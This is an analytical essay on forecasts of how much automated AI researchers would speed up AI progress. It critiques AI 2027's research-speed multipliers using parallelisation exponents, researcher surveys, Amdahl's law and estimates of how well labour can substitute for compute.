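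It may be impossible to convert the progress made by very capable systems into years of human-only research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation would never make, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The multiplier for those discoveries would be infinite, because no number of years of human-only research would produce them. They say they don't know how to handle this. AI 2027 shows the multiplier reaching a million by 2035, and they suggest reading that figure as a loose average over fields where AI is a thousand times as fast as humans and fields where humans would never have succeeded.

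## Estimating how much a larger and faster workforce speeds up research

The fully automated staff in AI 2027 is thirty times as numerous and thirty times as fast as a human staff, so it supplies 900 times the labour. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland expect software to improve only 25 times as fast. Most of the evidence for multipliers like this one is guesses by small groups of people.

### Why progress grows more slowly than the workforce

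In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI notes that a second identical factory doubles a manufacturer's output, but a second research team repeating the first team's work adds almost nothing, because nobody needs the same discovery twice. A hundredfold workforce therefore helps only if the company can find enough different things for it to do at once.

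Some steps in research have to happen in order. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous one.

Coordination takes effort too. One AI company researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) warned that extra staff might simply create more work for each other, such as code to review, and that adding engineers can slow a project down.

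Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls this lack of variety a severe limitation of current systems, but expects developers to eventually build AI teams more varied than human ones.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists summarise such losses in a single number, the parallelisation exponent, written λ (lambda). If a company multiplies its research labour by N at one moment, then

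new rate of progress = old rate × N^λ.

A hundred times the labour gives a hundred times the progress when λ is 1, but ten times the progress when λ is 0.5. λ covers only the effect of adding labour at one moment. Ideas also get harder to find over the years, and the models treat that as a separate effect.

Published values differ widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 to allow for researchers "stepping on toes", an assumption it takes from a study of the whole economy. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use about 0.7 for an increase from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for an increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of estimates for three fields of AI research.

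| Source of λ | λ | Speed-up from 30 times the staff | Speed-up from 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 117 | 631 |
| No losses | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 13 | 32 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, smaller increase | 0.7 | 11 | 25 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, larger increase | 0.3 | 2.8 | 4 |

A value of 1.40 means that doubling the staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers ever duplicate each other's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes the value is at most 1. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the high estimate may have come from better hardware, since computing power grew alongside the research staff in the years it covers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn that economists have tested such models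 only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

λ may also fall as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could start with the work that is easiest to divide, leaving work that is harder to divide for later arrivals. A value that fits a company's growth from 1,000 to 2,000 people could therefore be much too high for its growth to 50,000.

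### More copies and faster copies

λ applies to the number of copies, not their speed, because faster copies can still take dependent steps in order. If research never had to wait for a machine, making everyone thirty times as fast would make progress thirty times as fast, whatever the value of λ.

Applying the exponent to all 900 units of labour in AI 2027 would therefore understate the benefit of speed. With λ at 0.75, 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of 164. Applying the exponent only to the number of workers gives 30 × 30^0.75, or 385.

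Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments, because the chips that run them are no faster than before. If an experiment takes a day, a researcher at thirty times human speed could do a month of human work while it runs. The researcher can use that time to plan or analyse older results, but each extra hour of thought about the same data is probably worth less than the last.

### The fivefold multiplier

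Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder speeds up only one part of research, coding. They suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times as fast, counting the agents' numbers and skill as well as their speed. They then list what a company could do if coding took almost no time and guess how much each change would help, instead of applying an exponent to the hundredfold figure.

| Change | Guessed effect on the pace of research |
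|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting fewer experiments on bugs, and stopping failures early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by the copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from moving chips to the best team. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. Giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If the code were ready almost immediately, the team could work about five times as fast as it does now.

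The product of the guesses is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round the product down to 5 and stress that it is a guess. The interval is narrow because it was calculated as if the guesses were independent. The product would be 1.9 if the low end of every range were correct, and 18 if the high end were correct. Most of the items are ways of learning more from the same chips, so someone who overestimates or underestimates one may well do the same with the others.

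### Three estimates of the 25-fold multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare three methods of estimating the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, which automates all research labour. One method extends the list above with further gains, such as 2 to 8 times from the better judgment of a large group and 1.5 to 5 times from the better judgment of each researcher. It gives a speedup of 417 times, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They write that this "feels too high" and rely mainly on the other two methods, which give 26 and 24 times.

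The same method produced the multipliers of 417 and 5, so rejecting the first casts doubt on the second. The lists imply that a superhuman researcher speeds up research 72 times as much as a superhuman coder does, whereas the final forecasts of 25 and 5 imply only 5 times as much. If the method turns 5 into 72 and exaggerates other numbers by the same power, it would turn 2 into about 6, so the coder's multiplier could be 2 instead of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the implausible result as a reason for a lower figure, but they also left out a coder's help with choosing experiments, which is a reason for a higher one.

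The estimate of 26 starts with the company's existing researchers and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works thirty times as fast | 7 | Not given | Informal polls about computing power |
| There are thirty times as many of them | 3 | 1.5–6 | The authors' own list of uses for extra staff |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 1.25–5 | Survey of eight people |
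| They are all alike | About 0.5 | 0.25–0.95 | "Wild" guess |
| All four together | 26 | 8–139 | Product of the above |

#### Speed

The factor of 7 comes from the idea that people who work thirty times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that researchers would make 40% as much progress with a tenth of their usual computing power, and 22% as much with a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they round to 7.

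Those two percentages don't follow from a constant exponent. If a tenfold cut leaves 40%, a thirtyfold cut should leave

30^(log₁₀ 0.4) = 0.26, or 26%.

That would make the speed factor 7.8 and the final multiplier about 29 instead of 26, a difference too small to matter. The lower figure is defensible, because people who lose computing power would give up their least useful experiments first, so each further cut would remove experiments more useful than the last.

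The 40% itself matters much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls as evidence. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the computing power to speed up their research by a factor of 1.2 to 2, towards the high end of that range. But the calculation needs the effect of having less computing power, and only the other poll, answered by six AI safety researchers on Slack, asked about that. Their median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power they would make 60% as much progress, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought researchers at leading companies depended more on computing power than the respondents did.

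The table applies a constant exponent to different answers and leaves the other three factors unchanged.

| Progress left after a tenfold cut | Speed factor | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, lowest answer | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40%, authors' adjusted figure | 7.8 | 29 |
| 60%, median answer | 14 | 52 |
| 100%, highest answer | 30 | 110 |

The six people's answers are therefore consistent with anything from 10 to 110. They also concern having fewer chips, which is a slightly different problem from working faster. Someone with a tenth of the chips can run one experiment instead of ten and get its result as soon as before, but a researcher who works thirty times as fast has to wait thirty times as long for every result, measured in their own working hours, unless the company can finish the experiment sooner by spreading it over more chips.

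#### Numbers, skill and sameness

A factor of 3 from thirty times the staff corresponds to a λ of 0.32, and the range of 1.5 to 6 corresponds to 0.12 to 0.53. All of these are well below the 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so AI 2027 does account for the difficulty of dividing up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the extra workers to watch experiments as they run, design each one more carefully, and pursue theory and other work that needs few chips.

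The skill factor comes from the eight employees' median answer that an all-best staff would be 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one. A real staff is a mixture, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it is already halfway from all-median to all-best on a multiplicative scale. An all-best staff would then be faster than the real one by the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed 4 instead of 6.25, which would make the factor 2 and the final multiplier 21.

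The discount for sameness has no survey behind it, but it halves the result. Without it, the multiplier would be 52.

#### Beyond the best human researcher

The later multipliers in AI 2027 are based on the same survey. When the respondents considered only skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, the median difference between an all-median and an all-best staff was a factor of 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps beyond the best human. Since 3.25² is about 10, its multiplier is 10 × 25 = 250. For artificial superintelligence, a further 1.25 tenfold jumps would multiply progress by about 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 8 × 250 = 2,000.

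These figures rely on extrapolating eight people's opinions of their colleagues far beyond any colleague they have had. If the median answer had been 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier would have been 100 instead of 250.

### Interviews with five researchers

The estimate of 24 comes from Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees had to imagine each person at their company replaced by thirty digital copies, all as skilled as the original and thirty times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

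The interviewer first asked how long a past project of at least a month would have taken in this situation, and then how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. Finally, the researchers estimated the gains from four improvements: experiments without bugs, better experimental design, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips. The last column below shows the product of these four estimates for each researcher who gave all of them.

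| Researcher | Past project | Overall pace of AI progress | Product of the four improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years of normal progress, 3 times over 30 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years | Incomplete |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times over 60 years | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years, about 3 times over 10 | Incomplete |
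| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years, 5 to 10 times over 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the researchers' answers about overall pace as a range of 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. (The geometric mean suits multipliers because it averages them by ratio. For 2 and 8 it gives 4, which is twice 2 and half of 8.) The researchers disagreed on whether the advantage would grow. Researcher 1 expected it to double over a longer stretch of progress, while researcher 4 expected it to fall by two-thirds.

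Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the specific improvements multiply to a geometric mean of 14, well above the direct answers. If that average covers all five researchers, researcher 3 accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without that person, the average is a little under 4 for the specific improvements and about 3.5 for the direct answers, so the gap is weak evidence that breaking a speed-up into parts makes people exaggerate. Most of the specific answers also referred only to the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them would exaggerate the overall gain even if each was correct.

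Kokotajlo and Lifland start with the answer of 5 and double it, because the question covered all AI progress and software accounts for only about half of that. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for skill, which gives 25. Their simulation gives 24.

The agreement with 26, which they describe as surprising, is weaker than it looks, because the two estimates share the factor of 2.5 and only the 26 includes a discount for sameness. The interviewees imagined copies of all their colleagues, who would keep their different strengths, whereas the superhuman researchers are mostly copies of each other. The estimates are 26 and about 12 if both are discounted, and 52 and about 25 if neither is. A factor of two is still a small disagreement, given that the polls alone allow a factor of ten.

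Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress. It also stresses how uncertain they were. The company the interviewees imagined will probably never exist, because real AI systems will be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### The slow corporation

Nobody has seen a company with a fast automated workforce, so Greenblatt and Lifland ask people to imagine a company with less labour than today's companies have.

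The hypothetical company NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100s and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 researchers, none better than the median at a leading company. It has enough extra chips to do as much computing in that week as NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves.

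The third company, AutomatedCorp, has 200,000 world-class researchers, who do fifty years of work in the time NormalCorp's researchers do one, again with the same total computing. Its labour advantage over NormalCorp is roughly the same as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. Greenblatt therefore argues that if losing that much labour would make a company ten times less productive, gaining it should make a company at least about ten times more productive. His best guess is about twenty times.

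SlowCorp is a useful test of consistency. Many people who doubt that automation would speed up research much would also expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. They have to explain why reducing labour from today's level would slow research much more than increasing it would speed research up, though several explanations are possible.

**Large teams waste more labour.** To compensate, Greenblatt and Lifland gave SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but AutomatedCorp fifty times as many. With a λ of 0.7 for the fivefold difference and 0.3 for the fiftyfold one, each changes effective labour by a factor of about three.

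People may get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because they need time to get started and to switch between tasks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, but people might also get more than fifty times as much done in fifty years as in one.

SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains thousands of equally good ones. A few exceptional people may produce most of the good ideas. If so, losing them would slow research more than adding many more like them would speed it up.

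**Labour and chips may already be in balance.** A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but would gain little from a hundred times as much water on the same land. Similarly, a company that has spent sensibly on both staff and chips could be slowed greatly by losing most of either, yet gain little from a large increase in only one. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in roughly the twelve years after AlexNet, an image-recognition system, without making either input useless. However, that growth was gradual, so researchers had time to change their methods.

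The guess of ten may overstate how much labour matters in the long run. SlowCorp's 800 people would have to use 500 million chips with methods that suit a company with far more researchers per chip. Part of SlowCorp's failure would come from this sudden mismatch, and a company that had always worked under its conditions would have developed better methods. AutomatedCorp's methods would suit a company with fewer researchers per chip, but it would have plenty of labour to adapt them.

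Greenblatt and Lifland answer the general objection with a story about aliens who are fifty times slower than humans and no better at research than a median researcher. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to them. If the aliens argued that extra labour would hardly help, they would be wrong, and we can't tell from our own position that we are not like them. The story puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that returns to labour fall sharply just above today's level, but showing that they don't would take an experiment.

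The guess of twenty is also much lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's step-by-step method would give. Extending their factors to fifty times the speed and fifty times the staff gives 70 to 90. This leaves out their discount for sameness, because Greenblatt and Lifland assume that sameness isn't a problem. Both arguments therefore imply a large speed-up, but their estimates for the same workforce differ by about a factor of four.

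### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell considers this implausible. He argues that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers it hired, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

He proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let a group divide its work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. A system for coordinating a team of AI agents is an example. The amount of useful research labour is then

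useful labour = the smaller of (labour available, labour that current tools can use at once).

Extra researchers help as usual up to the ceiling, but beyond it they add nothing until someone improves the tools, which is itself a research problem. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than humans, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without training. Automation might therefore raise the ceiling a lot at once, but would not remove it.

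What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, it never gets in the way, and the usual models remain correct.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

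A limit on how many researchers the company can use would have a limited effect on AI 2027's first fully automated workforce. Even if the company could use no more researchers than it would have had without automation, it would lose only the factor of 3 for numbers, and the multiplier would fall from 26 to about 9. The factor of 7 for speed could also shrink, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Trammell points out that more chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten a chain of dependent steps. The limit on numbers matters more later, when each software improvement adds researchers the company may be unable to use.

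Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The experiment would provide real evidence about λ for AI agents, which none of the surveys do. But because a small model trains quickly, the experiment would reveal more about coordination than about the long waits in research on the largest models.

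### Amdahl's law

Another common objection to large multipliers borrows a rule from computer design. Amdahl's law states that if a fraction f of a job goes S times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If 40% of the work goes ninety times as fast, the whole goes only 1.65 times as fast. Even infinite speed on that 40% would give no more than 1 / 0.6, or 1.67.

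Taken literally, the law means that AI 2027's multipliers hold only under strict conditions. Coding 100 times as fast would make all research five times as fast only if coding took up 81% of research time. Doing all mental work 30 times as fast would make research 25 times as fast only if everything else, including waiting for experiments, took up no more than 0.7% of the time. In the ten-week neural network project, the agent was active for only a tenth of the time, so a faster agent could have made the project at most 1.11 times as fast.

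Raising S soon adds little. With f at 90%, increasing S from 30 to 300 raises the overall speedup only from 7.7 to 9.7, whereas keeping S at 30 and raising f to 99% brings it to 23. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much an AI can produce with a unit of computing power from the share of research tasks it can do at all. Its model assumes that this share never reaches 100%.

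Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law holds only if the job stays the same. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. The law then limits the overall speedup to a factor of two. But if AI chooses experiments that are each three times as valuable, researchers can make three times as much progress from the same number of experiments.

The reply is correct, but it leaves open how much the choice of experiments could improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the best possible AI could be at least a thousand times as good as the best humans at choosing experiments, partly because they see no sign that differences in talent shrink near the top of the human range. Forethought's interviewees were divided. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help greatly. Another said that many people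 already choose well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

Fields may also differ in how closely they follow the law. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. The first two correspond to f and S. It is more useful to measure the strength of bottlenecks than to assume either that every slow task sets a hard limit or that researchers can always find a way around it.

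The reply to the Amdahl's law objection is also less persuasive for the superhuman coder than for the superhuman researcher. While humans still choose the experiments, the fivefold multiplier has to come from moving chips between projects, running smaller experiments and running fewer wasted ones. Several of Forethought's interviewees doubted that those gains would be large.

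## Checking whether experiments run short of computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company multiplies its workforce by a thousand without adding chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute as before. Sceptics argue that the supply of chips would then determine the pace of progress, no matter how many researchers the company had or how clever they were. Better planning would get more out of the compute for a while. But ideas get harder to find, so each discovery would take more experiments than the last, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments.

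### Compute per researcher

Dean allocates 14% of the leading company's 7 million H100-equivalents to experiments in the first quarter of 2027, or 980,000. AI 2027's March workforce does as much work as 1.5 million people, which leaves about two-thirds of an H100 for each. For 2024, Dean estimates 1,000 employees and 10,000 H100s for experiments, or 10 H100s per employee. Compute per researcher therefore falls to a fifteenth of its 2024 level, even though total compute for experiments grows almost a hundredfold.

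OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it used about half of its compute that year for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that training runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for only 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024. If that share was the same in 2025, up to 790,000 H100-equivalents went to other research and development, including experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of leading companies in the thousands. The table uses an assumed figure of 3,000 for OpenAI.

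| Company and date | H100-equivalents for experiments | Researchers or equivalents | H100-equivalents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company in 2024, Dean's estimate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025, with Dean's 5% for experiments | 87,000 | 3,000 | 29 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025, all research compute except final runs | 790,000 | 3,000 | 260 |
| AI 2027, March 2027 | 980,000 | 1.5 million | 0.65 |
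| AI 2027, September 2027 | 3.4 million | 3.75–15 million | 0.2–0.9 |

So in March 2027 in the scenario, each researcher has 45 to 400 times less compute than a researcher at OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

How severe the shortage looks depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Dean's budget for experiments in the first quarter is 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, only a seventh of what it took to train Agent-2. Dean puts GPT-4's training run at roughly a thousandth of Agent-2's, so the budget would cover about 140 runs of that size. If a useful experiment has to be that large, a workforce of the March size would do 375,000 researcher-years of labour in the three months, or about 2,700 for each experiment.

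### How well labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a builder short of mechanical diggers hires people with shovels. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the result, as when a taxi company short of cars gains little from hiring more drivers.

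The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function converts the two inputs into an amount of research effort:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, whether human or AI, and γ (gamma) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters at the start. For convenience, K, L and F are measured relative to today, so all three begin at 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use K^γ × L^(1−γ) there instead.

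Let labour rise a thousandfold while compute stays at 1, with γ at 0.5. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is 1/2 and the outer one is 2:

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² = 16.3² = 266.

If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1:

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) = 1.998.

A million times the labour would give an effort of 1.999998. The labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so effort can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2. For any σ below 1, the ceiling on effort is K × γ^(σ/(σ−1)).

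| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

By this formula, AI 2027 assumes a σ of about 0.97, since 900 times the labour speeds up its research 25-fold. The scenario therefore assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well. If σ were 0.7, the same workforce would speed up research only 4.5 times. If σ were 0.83, the multiplier could not exceed 32, which would rule out the scenario's later multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

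The figure of 0.7 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an argument by Epoch AI that a value this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy are mostly between 0.45 and 0.87, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

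Forethought gives several reasons for distrusting these borrowed values. The ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two in the studies, but by a factor of 900 in AI 2027. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, while the scenario's workers are also faster and more skilled. The studies also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks, but a company would still have to find out whether its new way of working was better, which may itself require experiments.

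The ceilings also depend on γ. Forethought uses 0.5 throughout and treats it as a minor parameter, but raising it to 0.75 lowers the ceiling for a σ of 0.83 from 32 to about 4. In a company that minimises its costs, γ is compute's initial share of spending on compute and researchers. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion and cites a report that it spent $4.1 billion on training its models. The other $5.6 billion had to cover salaries, serving customers and everything else. If researchers cost $1.4 billion, γ would be about 0.75, so using 0.5 may make the ceiling look much too high.

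### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their regression uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the listed years add up to 25.

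The labour figures are headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for each company's models in each year. Research compute is assumed to be a third of that, because The Information had reported a 1 to 3 ratio of research to training compute for OpenAI in 2024. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

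If companies minimise costs, these data reveal σ, because

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

Whitfill and Wu estimated the slope of the fitted line in two ways. Their raw-compute version uses the equation unchanged. Their frontier-experiment version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, which adds training compute to the right-hand side of the equation. The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets.

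| Data | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Simulations that allow for errors in the data raise the standard errors in the top row to 0.66 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier experiments.

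Whitfill and Wu say the results are qualitatively similar in every check, but this is true only of the frontier-experiment version. The raw-compute estimate of 0.89 is below 1, and the true value behind the estimate of 1.49 could easily be too, given its error of 0.67. The difference may matter less than it seems, since a σ of 0.89 with equal weights implies a ceiling of about 325.

The two versions produce opposite results because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. Companies do that only when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one, so σ comes out above 1. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so an experiment near that size cost more each year. Companies that spend a growing share on something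 as its price rises must find it hard to replace, so σ comes out below 1.

Both versions have serious problems. Companies may have bought more compute mainly because larger models worked so well, and the raw-compute version would count that as replacing people with chips. The frontier-experiment version assumes that research compute is a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit almost inevitable, so the fact that this version accounts for 98% of the variation is very little evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed much over time.

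### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Better data would help, but the choice between the two versions depends on whether tests on small models remain just as informative as the largest models grow. If they do, total compute is the right thing to count. If a useful test has to be some fixed fraction of the largest run, the right measure is the number of frontier experiments, which a company with a fixed stock of chips can't increase without cutting its training runs.

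Forethought, like Eth and Davidson, points out that experiments need less compute when algorithms are more efficient. If training a given model takes half the compute, a company can run twice as many tests of that size on the same chips. But the same efficiency gain lets the company train a more capable model in its largest run, so the tests may have to use larger models too. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if the best model were a GPT-12, researchers might learn little from tests on models the size of GPT-3 and might need something like a GPT-10.

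Extrapolating from small runs could get around this bottleneck. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI had already chosen its method, and predicting how one method will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of many new methods will be best at that size. Whitfill and Wu also note that a fixed factor of a thousand doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of possible experiments rises at the outset and then stops growing unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating.

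Forethought also argues from history. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to their size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This counts against the strictest form of the objection, but less against milder forms, because the number of AI researchers was also growing and may have made up for some of the shortage.

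Some of the measured progress may also have depended on the growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, while many other innovations helped about equally at every scale. The paper's conference version accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, with close to 90% of the doublings coming from innovations that help more at larger scale. According to the team's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain.

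A new design might need half as much compute as the old one for a small model, but only a hundredth as much for a large one. Anyone who keeps comparing the two as models grow would then record a fiftyfold improvement, although nobody had invented anything in the meantime. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have been of this kind, and would have been far smaller without the growth in compute. A workforce with a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth. Eth and Davidson raise a related worry that each increase in compute gave researchers new easy discoveries that had not been worth looking for at smaller sizes. Partly for this reason, they lower their estimate of r, the returns to research effort, to between 0.5 and 2.

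### Finding large-scale methods with small experiments

Researchers may be able to find a method in small experiments even if it helps mainly at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and its critics disagree about how often this is possible. The paper sorts the main algorithmic advances of the past decade by whether their benefit depends on compute, and tests some of them on two sizes of the small model nanoGPT. One of its co-authors concludes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from smaller versions.

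A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this claim false because researchers first developed the three largest advances on the list at tiny scale. The commenter accepts that larger experiments probably helped produce today's versions, but thinks careful work with small experiments might have found the same refinements. The commenter also thinks the nanoGPT tests can't settle the question, because they don't show whether anyone could have used small runs to predict the gains.

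The example of the transformer supports the commenter's view to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues detected its growing advantage by measuring how fast each design improved with compute and extending the trend. A company could do the same for new ideas, though it would need several small runs for each idea instead of one. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer had outperformed the alternatives. Researchers choosing among hundreds of untested designs would have to rely on small differences in slope, and a small error in a slope leads to a large error in the prediction when the trend is extended to a thousand times more compute.

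It is also uncertain how much software progress comes from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data may account for most of it. Studies of network designs don't show whether a dataset that is better for a small model is also better for a large one.

### Using fewer or smaller experiments

A large workforce could also waste less compute. Eth and Davidson expect similar savings to Kokotajlo and Lifland, such as fewer bugs and experiments stopped earlier. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses for improvements of this kind multiply to only about a sixfold gain, while compute per researcher falls fifteenfold by March 2027 in the scenario. A company can also eliminate each kind of waste only once.

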